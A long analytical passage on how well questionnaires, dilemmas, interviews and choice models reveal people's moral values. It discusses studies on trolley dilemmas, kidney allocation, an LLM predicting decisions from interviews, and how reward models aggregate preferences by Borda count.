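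People who said they had relied on intuition were not detectably more likely than others to choose the cost–benefit option in the standard dilemmas (0.13), but they were clearly more likely to choose it in the reversed dilemmas (0.69). These two figures give a c of 0.41 and an a of −0.28, which suggests that people who rely on intuition favour both the cost–benefit option and doing nothing. A study using only standard dilemmas would have missed both tendencies because they nearly cancel out in those dilemmas.

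This calculation assumes that the dilemmas differ only in which option requires action, but Cheung and colleagues used different stories for the two kinds. Giving a heart to a younger patient may feel right in a way that attacking an outpost near civilians doesn't. A better test would use both versions of each story, so that the surgeon must sometimes act to follow the waiting list and sometimes to bypass it. Even then, a person may dislike one particular act. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish emotional reactions to an action from reactions to its outcome. Maria might refuse to push a man off a bridge because pushing him feels horrible, yet have no objection to a surgeon's decision that would lead to a patient's death.

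Crossing action and principle in this way takes many more questions. The CNI model tries to separate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms and a general preference for inaction. Cheung and colleagues note that measuring individuals with it requires many dilemmas and that the results have been only weakly and inconsistently related to established scales. With a few dilemmas per person, researchers can detect an action confound in a group but probably can't correct for it in Maria's case.

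### Predicting an answer from something close to it

A questionnaire can also predict a choice because it asks about nearly the same thing. One care item in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks whether people agree that it can never be right to kill a human being. Someone who strongly agrees will probably refuse to push the man off the footbridge, but predicting this correctly tells us little more than that she gives similar answers to similar questions. The Oxford scale has the same problem because it asks about willingness to sacrifice some people for the benefit of others, which is what sacrificial dilemmas test.

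The Decision Process Scale is an extreme case, because it asks people about the choice they have just made. One item asks how much they relied on rules when making their decision, and another asks how important it was that their chosen action would have better consequences than the alternative. Answers about rules and consequences predicted choices much more strongly than the general scales did. Once the model included these answers, the Oxford scale no longer made a clear contribution. But a surgeon who has just followed the waiting list has an obvious reason to say that rules were important to her, even if she only thought of the rule afterwards. The scale may still be a good way to study how people explain a decision, but it provides much weaker evidence that lasting values predict choices than a questionnaire about general views does.

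The amount of overlap is harder to tell in *Fear of Missing Out's (FoMO) relationship with moral judgment and behavior* (McKee, Senthilnathan and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies FoMO, which is anxiety about missing rewarding experiences that others may be having. Participants read 14 stories about moral violations, such as driving at 100 mph to get home for the Super Bowl halftime show, and rated each act from −100 (morally wrong) to 100 (morally right). In the first of three studies, with 283 Americans, the best machine learning model predicted moral judgments with an R² of 0.61. The best models in the other two studies reached 0.63 and 0.60.

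These are high figures for moral judgments. The most important predictor in all three studies was "personal prediction", which accounted for 41 to 51% of the weight in one of the models. This item asked people how likely they were to do something similar in real life. Despite its name, it didn't ask them to predict their own judgments, which would have made the result almost worthless. Maria can think that speeding is wrong and still expect to speed, so her answer doesn't simply repeat her judgment.

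Still, participants gave both answers about the same 14 stories, one after the other. Maria may not want to admit that she would do something she has just called very wrong. The second most important predictor, at about 30%, was how far participants agreed with statements such as that the situation was a moral issue. They rated these statements for the same stories just before judging them. Together, the two predictors accounted for at least 70% of the weight in every study, and no other predictor reached 10%.

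Careless answering could strengthen the correlation between lenient judgments and predicted misbehavior. The average moral judgment was around −55, and the average person rated their chance of doing something similar at about 2 out of 7. Someone who clicked the middle of every scale would average 0 on judgment and 4 on prediction, and so would look unusually lenient and unusually likely to misbehave. A few people like that can create a strong correlation even if none of them has lenient values.

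McKee and colleagues also fitted models that used only traits, demographics and the experimental conditions. These accounted for 25%, 11% and 26% of the variance in moral judgments (by adjusted R²), much less than the roughly 60% with the overlapping questions. The comparison is inexact because these were different kinds of model and left out a few people with extreme answers, but it suggests that most of the unusually high accuracy came from questions about the same stories. The models predicted each person's average judgment across all 14 stories, so they could do well by capturing how harsh each person is in general, even if they couldn't predict which acts that person would condemn most.

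A better test would use people's predictions about seven of the stories to predict their judgments of the other seven on another day. This would remove the overlap between stories, but not the effect of people's habits in using scales. To remove that effect, the test also needs a different format, such as asking which of two acts is worse. It needs different topics too, since a value is supposed to guide choices across situations.

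Suppose, for example, that a value accounts for 20% of the variance in people's answers, a view about one topic for 20%, a reaction to the answer format for 20% and noise for 40%, and that these parts are unrelated to one another. The correlation between two answers is then the sum of the shares they have in common.

| | Same format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| New topic | 0.40 | 0.20 |

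Most studies report something like the top left figure, but only the 0.20 at the bottom right reflects the value alone. Psychologists use larger tables of this kind, called multitrait–multimethod matrices, to check whether different measures of a trait agree because of the trait itself or because they share a method. The new topics must be ones where the value should matter. If Maria's concern for parents predicts her views on parental leave, that is good evidence that the concern is lasting, but its failure to predict her views on speeding would be only weak evidence against that.

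### When the context is a reason

New wording sometimes gives people a good reason to answer differently, although all of these tests count a changed answer as a sign that something other than a value affected it. Someone who reads that a programme will save 200 people may take it to mean at least 200, and someone who reads that 400 people will die may think that more could. If so, the certain programme really does sound better in the first description, and people who change their answer are not being inconsistent. McDonald and colleagues say that this reply to framing research is controversial and has to be assessed case by case. In the disease problem, researchers could write "exactly 200" and "exactly 400" and see how much of the effect remains.

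Other people's opinions can also be either a good reason to change an answer or a distraction. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, gave 2,159 people dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. After giving a verdict, some participants saw what share of the forum's users agreed with them, but none of the arguments. They then changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% for people who did an unrelated task. They may have wanted to fit in, or they may have reasonably inferred from so much disagreement that they had overlooked something. Both explanations predict the change, so a model that learns only from the final verdicts can't distinguish between them.

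People's answers may also be consistent within each context. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, 1,745 people judged two versions of a war dilemma, which differed in how willing the people involved were. Each version had 21 scenarios with different numbers of soldiers saved and civilians sacrificed. The researchers predicted that people who changed their judgments between versions would still make few inconsistent choices within each one. Such consistency would be evidence against random guessing, and many people would consider willingness morally relevant. But a person could also be perfectly consistent while giving too much weight to the word "die", so consistency within each version isn't enough to show that the difference between them matters to her.

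Another approach is to show people both cases and let them reconsider. In *Fallible but improvable*, participants who had rated a pair of cases differently could later change their ratings. They made the ratings equal 38% of the time when the cases appeared on separate screens again, and 52% of the time when the cases appeared together. Asking people directly whether their first answers were consistent made no clear further difference. Some may have matched their ratings just to look consistent, but the results suggest that many people don't stand by the difference once they can see it.

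Overall, 30% of the inconsistent pairs stayed exactly as inconsistent as before. People left some of these unresolved even after acknowledging the inconsistency. They may not have cared enough to change their answers, or they may have seen a moral difference between the cases that the researchers had missed. Their ratings would be the same either way, so researchers would have to ask them why they kept the difference.

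## Checking inferred values against behaviour and reasons

Researchers can check an inferred value against a person's behaviour and stated reasons. If Maria has a lasting concern for people with children to raise, it should influence her choices when they have real consequences, as well as her answers on a form. She should also recognise that concern when someone asks why she chose as she did.

A successful prediction of behaviour makes some rival explanations less likely. The word "die" in a questionnaire may raise Maria's care score, but it has no obvious way to affect how many hours she spends looking after a sick neighbour. If the score predicts those hours, her reaction to the wording probably doesn't explain why. Her group still could explain it, since people in her church may both score high on care and help their neighbours.

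A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because behaviour has confounds too. Suppose a model indicates that Maria gives priority to parents, but she then sits on a hospital committee and votes for a childless patient. The model may be wrong about her, or she may have followed the committee's rules, deferred to a doctor or overlooked the line about the other patient's children.

Votes in the European Parliament have real consequences, but members usually vote with their party group, partly because they agree with it and partly because it expects them to. Szép, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2023), in *Moral rhetoric in discrete choice models*, therefore studied when members broke with their group as well as how they voted. They measured how closely the tweets of 328 members resembled lists of moral words, and found that the scores helped explain votes on 24 subjects. But they warn that a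 politician's words show the values she wants to project, which may not be her own. They cite earlier research in which liberals used more loyalty language than conservatives, although conservatives care more about loyalty.

### Choices with something at stake

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018) is the best-known comparison of hypothetical answers with a real choice. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets told participants that five mice were about to get a painful electric shock, and that they could send the shock to a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas did not predict their choice about the mice. People who faced the mouse dilemma only on paper were about twice as likely to spare the single mouse as those who believed the shock was real.

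The only result that counts against using hypothetical answers to compare people's values is that they failed to predict individuals' real choices. An overall difference between hypothetical and real choices might arise because real mice make everyone more willing to act, without changing who is most willing. But each person made just one real choice, which is a noisy measure of any lasting tendency, so the study could have missed a weak link between people's hypothetical answers and their behaviour.

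In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) describes the results with mice as mixed and cites criticism of them and a 2025 replication by Bostyn and colleagues. In another 2025 study, Bostyn and colleagues asked people to make choices about painful but medically safe shocks to other people. According to Dickinson, answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas predicted those choices to some extent.

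Dickinson's own experiment used trolley dilemmas with real money at stake. He recruited 301 people who had answered six hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, and showed them 15 pictures of a trolley heading for up to five money bags, with up to five more on a sidetrack. Each bag represented another participant's $1 bonus. Participants could do nothing, or pull a lever to destroy the bags on the sidetrack instead. Dickinson then randomly picked groups of participants, a scenario and a decision-maker, and the decision-maker's choice determined which of the others lost their bonus. The decision-maker's own bonus was safe, so neither option was more selfish.

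He called doing nothing an immoral omission if pulling the lever would have destroyed fewer bags, and pulling the lever an immoral commission if it saved nothing overall. The first label is questionable, because it also covers people who refuse on principle to sacrifice one bonus to save five. The table shows how much more likely people were to fit each label if their hypothetical answers had fitted it years before. The figures control for age, sex, sleepiness, concern for others' payoffs and score on a reasoning test.

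| Choices with real money | Increase in probability | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|
| At least one immoral omission | 18 points | 0.035 |
| At least one immoral commission, counting ties | 13 points | 0.072 |
| At least one immoral commission, not counting ties | 5 points | not significant |
| Fewest bags destroyed in every scenario without a tie | 13 points | 0.003 |
| Fewest bags destroyed whenever both tracks held different, non-zero numbers of bags | 7 points | 0.058 |

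Answers on paper contained some information about choices with consequences, even after several years. But about 87% of participants destroyed the fewest bags whenever there was money on both tracks and the numbers differed, so predicting this for everyone would already be highly accurate. Only about 5% ever made an immoral omission, so the 18-point figure depends on about 14 people.

It is also unclear what the earlier answers measured. Someone who clicks without reading will sometimes destroy three bonuses to save none, and may have been just as careless five years earlier. People who did better on the reasoning test, which measures how well they resist tempting wrong answers, made fewer immoral choices of both kinds. The earlier answers still predicted the later ones when the model included this score, so the score can't fully explain the link, but a six-question test is an imperfect measure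 of how carefully people think.

Some traits that predicted the hypothetical answers did not predict the real choices. In Dickinson's earlier study, people with "dark" personality traits such as sadism and psychopathy gave more immoral answers to hypothetical dilemmas. With money at stake, they were no more likely than others to make immoral choices, and were slightly less likely to make an immoral omission. However, only $1 was at stake, and about 80% of the sample came from the quarters of the original group with the darkest and least dark personalities.

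### Moral questionnaires and daily life

Predicting behaviour from a general moral questionnaire is harder than predicting it from a set of trolley dilemmas, because the behaviour may look nothing like the questions. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) compared people's moral scores with their self-reported behaviour in daily life across three Dutch studies.

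In the first study, 2,320 members of a survey panel answered six questions about care and fairness from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Three months later, they reported whether they did voluntary work for causes such as human rights or the environment, and how many hours a week they had spent caring for someone informally. Their scores were not detectably related to either.

In the second study, in May 2020, 1,396 people, most of them young and highly educated, reported how closely they had followed the Dutch rules during the first Covid lockdown. They also answered 12 questions from the Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire, which treats moral values as solutions to problems of living together. The strongest link was between fairness and social distancing. People who scored one standard deviation higher on fairness scored, on average, 0.15 standard deviations higher on distancing.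 Adding the four moral values to age, sex and education explained only 1.3 to 2.7% more of the variance in compliance.

Some of this weakness could come from noisy scales. Fairness and distancing both had a reliability of about 0.6, judging by how consistently people answered the questions on each scale. If we treat 0.15 as a correlation and correct it for noise in both measures, it rises to about 0.25. Fairness would still account for only about 6% of the variance in distancing.

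The third study compared general questions with more specific ones. In it, 2,379 panel members reported how often they ate chicken and meat substitutes. A month later they answered the six general questions about care and fairness, as well as six about animals, such as whether society has a moral obligation to promote animal welfare.

| Moral score | Link with eating chicken | Link with eating meat substitutes |
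|---|---|---|
| General score, on its own | 0.009 | 0.074 |
| General score, with the animal score in the model | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Animal score, with the general score in the model | −0.066 | 0.225 |

The animal score predicted the use of meat substitutes about three times as strongly as the general score had. Adding it to a model that already contained the general score and background facts raised the explained variance from 5.2% to 9.9%. It hardly predicted how often people ate chicken, but chicken consumption is a poor measure of concern for animals or the climate, because someone who worries about either might replace beef with chicken.

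People answered the moral questions after reporting what they ate. Those who had switched to meat substitutes may have come to care more about animals or wanted their opinions to match their diet. Van den Berg and colleagues also point out that participants may not regard all these behaviours as moral. If Maria washes her hands only to protect herself, her handwashing doesn't show whether she acts on her moral values.

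A weak link with one behaviour may still be part of a stronger link with a general pattern. If a score correlates at r with each of n behaviours, and the behaviours correlate with one another at ρ, then its correlation with their average is

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.10, the correlation is 0.15 for one behaviour but 0.34 for the average of ten. Maria's care score might then help predict how much she helps people overall but be almost useless for predicting whether she volunteers. The Dutch studies each covered only one or two areas of life, so they can't test this.

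### Reasons behind a kidney choice

Asking people to explain their choices can reveal what a model of those choices has left out. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should get a kidney and why.

Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a simple weighted sum can't represent. For example, an invented participant, Ana, ignores moderate drinking but takes 2 points off a patient's utility for six or more drinks a day. If equal numbers of patients have 0, 2, 4 and 6 drinks a day, drinking changes their utilities by 0, 0, 0 and −2 respectively. The best-fitting straight line falls by 0.3 per drink. This line gives Ana a 65% chance of choosing a non-drinker over an otherwise identical patient who has two drinks a day, although she is indifferent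 between them. It also gives her a 65% chance of choosing a patient who has four drinks over one who has six, although the true figure is 88%.

A model like this may still predict most of Ana's choices, especially if drinking rarely decides them. But it would get her reason wrong by representing her as counting every drink against a patient, when she cares only about heavy drinking.

Other participants simplified the task by ignoring some features or by giving patients points for each favourable feature. Someone who gives one point per advantage may treat one extra year of life the same as 20. A standard model assumes that the size of the advantage matters and that the weight of each feature shown stays the same across pairs.

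Six participants were unsure of some of their decisions, and some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Four changed their opinions during the interview. A model fitted only to choices may assign two patients nearly equal utility when someone hesitates between them. But Maria might hesitate because she doesn't know whether a patient's children are aged four or forty, and the choice could be easy once she knows.

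The interviews may not show how participants actually choose. Some psychologists think people often judge by intuition and invent reasons afterwards. If so, a neat rule may describe how Ana defends her choices better than how she makes them. Talking about the choices may also have led participants to form rules they didn't have before. One check would be to record the rule each person describes and test whether it predicts their choices on new pairs better than a weighted sum does.

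### An hour of conversation and 25 dilemmas

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested whether a model can predict people's decisions from what they say about themselves. They had a language model interview 46 adults in writing for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions on topics such as fears, relationships and conflicts between values, then three to five follow-up questions based on the answers, and wrote a summary of the person.

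The participants then responded to 25 everyday dilemmas adapted from psychology experiments. Seventeen had three or four options, seven used a 1-to-5 rating scale, and one required a ranking. The study used GPT-5 to predict each person's answers from different parts of the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, no information about the person | 0.392 |
| GPT-5, ten main questions and answers | 0.395 |
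| GPT-5, full transcript | 0.400 |
| GPT-5, summary only | 0.388 |
| Most common answer among the other participants | 0.407 |

The full transcript raised GPT-5's accuracy by only 0.008 (95% confidence interval −0.024 to 0.041), and guessing the majority's answer did slightly better. A second model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, scored 0.357 with the transcript and 0.372 without it. The study is too small to rule out a benefit of a few points. Its baselines were also unstable. GPT-5 with no information scored 0.427 among the first 20 participants and 0.365 among the other 26, while the majority's answer scored 0.358 and then 0.426.

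To find out where the predictions went wrong, Su and colleagues had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the transcripts twice. For each of 453 errors on the multiple-choice questions, the informed audit showed Claude the person's real answer, GPT-5's wrong prediction and its reasoning. Claude first looked for a passage that would help a careful reader tell the options apart. If it found one, it decided whether GPT-5 had overlooked the passage, failed to combine it with others or drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

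In 85% of the errors, the auditor found no such passage. GPT-5 overlooked the evidence in 3.8% of errors, failed to combine several passages in 4.4%, and reasoned badly from a relevant passage in 6.8%. In those last cases, it tended to predict that people would be more dutiful and agreeable than they were. For example, it predicted that people would talk things through with a friend who keeps cancelling plans, but they chose to pull away.

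In 60% of the cases that make up the 85%, the auditor found something related in the transcript, but it did not settle the question. The auditor also had to disregard passages that supported the wrong prediction as strongly as the true answer, and to count an answer as unpredictable if it contradicted what the person had said in the interview. Hindsight probably mattered too, because the auditor found useful evidence for 63% of a sample of correct predictions but only 15% of the wrong ones.

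The blind audit removed the hindsight by showing the auditor only the transcript and the questions. The auditor judged all 782 combinations of a person and a multiple-choice question and found relevant evidence for 52% of them. Most of this evidence was indirect, and only nine passages explicitly discussed the kind of situation in the question. GPT-5 was right 43% of the time when there was evidence and 41% when there was none, a difference that could easily be chance.

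Where there was evidence, the option it favoured matched the person's real answer only 35% of the time. Guessing the majority's answer would have been right in 48% of the same cases, making it more accurate than relying on what people said about themselves. A second auditor from the GPT-6 family reached much the same result. But no human checked either auditor's judgments, and two language models could make the same mistakes.

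Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal traits but not the policies people use to make decisions, though the evidence about traits is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Given two guesses, GPT-5 identified people's self-reported Myers–Briggs personality type 54% of the time with the follow-up questions, up from 33% with the main questions alone. But its success at classifying people as high or low on the Big Five, another set of personality traits, rose only from 60% to 62%.

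Participants may also have had few stable policies to find. Five pairs of dilemmas presented the same trade-off in two different ways, and participants took the same side in both versions only 33% of the time. Random answers would have matched about 29% of the time under the study's scoring rules. The paired dilemmas may have differed in ways that mattered to people, and a few options had no counterpart in the other dilemma. But if people's answers were this changeable, even a perfect account of their values would have predicted their choices poorly. A retest would help settle this.

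The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so even if the transcripts had predicted the answers well, that would not have been evidence about real decisions. Unlike the interviews of Park and colleagues, the transcripts may have had too little in common with the questions to predict the answers. People who talk about their fears and relationships may never mention anything like the dilemma they are asked about next.

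### From a general value to a particular decision

General measures may predict so little because general values leave particular decisions open, or because researchers ask about values at the wrong level of detail.

Van den Berg and colleagues argue that a value affects behaviour only if someone notices that it is relevant, judges that it favours a particular act, decides to follow that judgment and does so. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, all four succeed only 24% of the time (0.7⁴), even for someone who holds the value sincerely. The steps may overlap or happen instantly by intuition, but the situation can change the outcome at each one.

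People who know which value matters to them may still not know what to do. Someone who cares about others might speed to get his mother to hospital, while someone who cares just as much might keep to the limit to avoid hurting anyone. How people weigh one value against another also depends on the situation. Van den Berg and colleagues imagine a civil servant who generally puts fairness above loyalty and so refuses to do a friend a favour with a permit. If that friend and a stranger were drowning and he could save only one, he would probably save the friend rather than choose at random. A questionnaire that asks how important fairness and loyalty are in general can't record how he weighs them in each case.

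The results for meat substitutes suggest that more specific questions help. Once the model included people's feelings about animals, their general concern for care and fairness explained almost no further variation. Most of the variation still remained unexplained, though. Su and colleagues had less success with specific questions in their interviews. They asked 26 participants four fixed follow-up questions, including one about a principle the participant usually follows and a time they broke it. GPT-5 cited the answers in 59% of its multiple-choice predictions for these people, but its overall accuracy was 0.394, compared with 0.402 with the personalised follow-ups instead.

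Su and colleagues suggest asking about situations much closer to the decisions a model has to predict. This would probably improve accuracy, but the closer a question is to the choice itself, the less a correct prediction reveals about values.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask about a concern at an intermediate level, such as whether people with dependants deserve priority when help is scarce, and test whether the answers predict decisions about kidneys, emergency housing and flexible working hours. If the answers predicted all three much better than a care score did, the original questionnaire was probably too vague. If each decision could be predicted only with a separate question, people's general values would seem to leave a lot open, and what they had reported would be closer to a set of preferences. The evidence so far better supports the view that general values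 leave decisions open, although better questions can recover part of what those values miss. Maria's vote for a childless patient is therefore weak evidence against her concern for parents, because she may have felt that concern and still decided that the childless patient needed the kidney more.

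## What a choice model can determine from choices

Many of the problems so far come from having too few answers, or from answers that change with the wording. Suppose those problems disappear, and Maria judges every possible pair of patients as often as anyone likes, never tires or changes her mind, and chooses exactly as the logistic rule predicts. Researchers would then know the exact probability that she picks patient A over patient B, for any A and B, but they still wouldn't know her utilities.

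The rule has a noise term, s, which analysts usually set to 1 and leave out:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB) / s)).

Solving for the utilities gives

(uA − uB) / s = ln(P / (1 − P)).

If Maria picks A 73% of the time, the right-hand side is 1, so her answers to this pair show only that the difference in utility is as large as the noise.

### No zero and no unit

Choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding 100 to every patient's utility doesn't change them. Maria's choices can show that she thinks giving the kidney to A is better than giving it to B, but not whether she thinks either decision is good. Reward models have the same limitation, because an annotator who picks the better of two terrible chatbot answers produces the same data as one who picks the better of two excellent ones.

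*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that fitted utilities are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators compare poems only with poems and computer programs only with programs, a developer could add 100 to every poem's score and the model would fit the data equally well. Likewise, if both patients in every pair had the same number of children, any weight on children would fit Maria's choices equally well.

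The unit of utility is arbitrary too. A 73% choice rate fits a utility difference of 1 with noise of 1, or a difference of 2 with noise of 2. Multiplying all the utilities and the noise by the same number doesn't change the choice rates, so setting the noise to 1 is only a convention.

Ratios between differences don't depend on either convention. Maria's weights might be 1 for a decade of life and 0.5 for a child, or 10 and 5 with ten times the noise, but in both cases two children count as much as a decade. These ratios are enough for a hospital that only wants to know how Maria trades one consideration against another. They don't show how much better off she would be with one decision than another, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns against treating a learned reward as a measure of welfare without further assumptions.

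### Careless or indifferent

The missing unit matters most when researchers compare people. Suppose Maria cares a lot about who gets the kidney but answers the survey while watching television, and Jonas cares much less but reads every line.

| | Maria | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| True weight on a decade of life | 4 | 1 |
| True weight on a child | 2 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 4 | 1 |
| Chance of choosing a patient with one more decade to gain | 73% | 73% |
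| Chance of choosing a patient with one more child | 62% | 62% |

Their choice probabilities are the same for every pair of patients, so a model will give them both weights of 1 and 0.5. Asking them again only measures the same percentages more precisely. (This works because Maria cares four times as much about everything. If Jonas cared less only about children, the ratio between his weights would be different and his choices would reveal it.)

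Less noisy choices produce larger fitted weights, so a questionnaire could appear to predict a value when it doesn't. Suppose people with high care scores also take surveys more carefully. They will have larger fitted weights on children even if they care about children no more than other people do. Their weights on years of life and drinking will also be larger, so researchers should check whether the care score predicts the weight on children relative to the other weights. Noise also affects averages. If a hospital averages its staff's fitted weights to write an allocation policy, someone with half the noise will have twice the influence.

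Some models try to estimate each person's noise. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that all annotators share one reward, r, but differ in how closely they follow it:

P(answer 1 over answer 0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (r1 − r0))).

In Liu and colleagues' model, the difference in reward between two answers is multiplied by a number k, which depends on facts about the annotator, such as age or education. Annotators with a large k nearly always pick the answer with the higher reward, those with a k of zero choose at random, and those with a negative k tend to pick the one with the lower reward. Only the product of k and the reward difference affects choices, so the model would fit the data equally well if every k were doubled and every reward halved. Liu and colleagues rule this out by fixing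 part of k in advance.

This model can separate noise from strength of preference only because it assumes a shared reward. If everyone wants the same thing equally strongly, anyone whose choices are closer to 50–50 must be noisier. Liu and colleagues therefore interpret k as rationality or expertise, and a negative k as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. But if people want different things, then under the same model someone who cares less will appear less rational, and someone with the opposite values will appear adversarial. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a similar scale but does not assume that it measures annotators' noise, because annotators may also disagree when the task is unclear or when they have legitimately different preferences.

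Response times can help without assuming that everyone wants the same thing. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of choices between two options. In this model, noisy evidence builds up in favour of one option or the other until it reaches a threshold, b, and the person chooses. On average the evidence moves at a rate v, which is the difference in utility. The probability of choosing A is

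P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)).

Suppose Maria has a strong preference and a low threshold (v = 1, b = 0.5), while Jonas has a weak preference and a high threshold (v = 0.5, b = 1). Both choose A 73% of the time, but Jonas takes four times as long on average, because average response time is proportional to b / v when choice probabilities are equal. With enough timed answers from each, researchers could estimate both v and b. They would still have to assume that the evidence is equally noisy for both people, since doubling a person's v, b and evidence noise would change neither their choices nor their response times.

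### Coin-flippers and firm opponents

Researchers can only fit a separate model to Maria if they know which answers are hers, and many preference datasets are anonymous. Suppose 1,000 people each judge the same pair of patients once, and 500 choose each patient. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that at least three very different populations would produce this result:

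- Everyone is torn between the patients and chooses at random.
- Half of the people would always choose A, and the other half would always choose B.
- Nobody has an opinion, and they all pick someone because the form requires it.

More one-sided results are ambiguous too. If 70% of people choose A, up to 60% of everyone asked may have no opinion. Those people would split evenly, so half of them, or 30% of the total, would choose A, along with all of the other 40%.

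Asking the same people twice distinguishes coin-flippers from firm opponents. When the group splits evenly, two randomly chosen people disagree 50% of the time. Coin-flippers contradict themselves just as often, but firm opponents never do. Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a general measure:

persistent disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers).

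For an evenly split pair, this measure is 0 if everyone flips a coin and 1 if everyone has a firm view. In Boerstler and colleagues' second kidney study, people would contradict themselves on about 24% of retests of the evenly split pair, so the measure is 2 × (0.50 − 0.24), or about 0.52. This figure is rough because it treats everyone as equally stable.

Repeated answers alone can't distinguish people who are torn from people with no opinion, because both groups answer at random. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeated answers combined with an option to abstain identify the group's average leaning, its persistent disagreement and the share of people with no opinion. They tested this only on simulated data, and their model treats a tie, a refusal and a lack of opinion as the same response. The differences matter to a hospital that has to make a decision. If everyone is torn, either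 decision may be acceptable to most people. If the group is split into two firmly opposed halves, either decision will upset one of them. If nobody has an opinion, the hospital should probably explain the choice better and ask again.

With three or more options, pairwise choices may not reveal how people rank them all, even if we know that people have firm views. Suppose a hospital is considering three rules: A gives priority to parents, B to whoever has waited longest, and C is a lottery. In one town, half the residents rank the rules ABC and half CBA. In another, half rank them ACB and half BCA. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both towns, yet the compromise is B in the first town, where nobody ranks it last, and C in the second.

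*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three responses, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends richer feedback for the same reason. In this example, though, researchers could instead ask each resident about all three pairs and record which answers came from the same person. Without that record, asking more residents would not help.

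### The voting rule inside preference learning

A developer who fits one set of utilities to a mixed population combines people's preferences, even if unintentionally. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how the standard method does this. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the criterion the annotator used. One well-known dataset combines some annotators' judgments of which chatbot answer was more helpful with other annotators' judgments of which was less harmful.

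Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people compare all pairs of options equally often, the fitted utilities rank the options by their Borda count, a long-established voting rule. Here, an option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. The utilities give this ranking because fitting adjusts them until each option's predicted total wins across all opponents equal its actual total. A higher utility means more predicted wins, so the option with the most actual wins gets the highest utility, regardless of how much people cared about each win. Developers often add a small penalty for large utilities, but this doesn't change the ranking.

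A case from the paper can be written as a vote by ten people on the hospital's three rules. The numbers are each voter's utility from each rule, and everyone votes for the rule that gives them more utility.

| | A: parents first | B: longest wait first | C: lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six voters | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Three voters | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| One voter | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
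| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

Rule A beats both of the others by six votes to four and has by far the highest average utility. But B beats C by nine votes to one, which raises B's average vote share to (40 + 90) / 2 = 65%, above A's 60%. Preference learning therefore ranks B first. A logistic model fitted to these votes predicts that B will win 54% of comparisons with A, although A actually wins 60%. If people had compared only A and B, the model would have ranked A first, so adding the least popular rule changes which of the other two ranks higher.

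The six voters could also get their way by lying. If they claimed to prefer the lottery to the longest wait, B's average share would fall to 35% and A would come first with 60%.

Borda can be a reasonable rule because it limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to such people could be dangerous. But it can neglect a minority with a lot at stake. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot's users mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. A model trained on those users' comparisons will learn to mention the grant less, even if mentioning it matters far more to the poorer students than omitting it matters to everyone else. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on the comparisons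 without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count, so it has the same problem.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if hidden context adds independent random variation, with the same distribution, to each option's utility. Brief lapses of attention might come close to meeting this condition, but a lasting disagreement over whether parents should have priority doesn't, because it affects some options much more than others.

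No analysis of the same comparisons can always recover average utility. Suppose half the residents of one town value rule A 3 points above rule B, and the other half value it 1 point below, so A is 1 point better on average. In another town, half value A 1 point above B and half value it 3 points below, so A is 1 point worse on average. If all residents vote for the rule they prefer, both towns split 50–50. As with Maria and Jonas, the votes show who prefers A but not how strongly.

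Repeated answers would distinguish the towns if everyone chose with the same amount of noise. With noise of 1, residents who value A 3 points above B would choose it 95% of the time, while those who value it 1 point above would choose it 73% of the time. Echenique and colleagues show that researchers can estimate the average difference in utility from one timed choice per anonymous person if everyone has the same threshold. In simulations, their estimate moved closer to the true average as the sample grew, while the standard method's estimate converged to a wrong value.

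Their evidence from real people is weaker. In a dataset of 98 people choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, the method using response times gave weights that were closer in direction to the average of individuals' weights (a similarity of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match), but the standard method already reached about 0.993. The individual weights came from fitting the logistic rule to each person's choices, so they weren't an independent measure of how strongly people felt. The method also assumes a common threshold, which rules out the possibility that Maria is hastier than Jonas. The usual datasets for training chatbots don't record response times.

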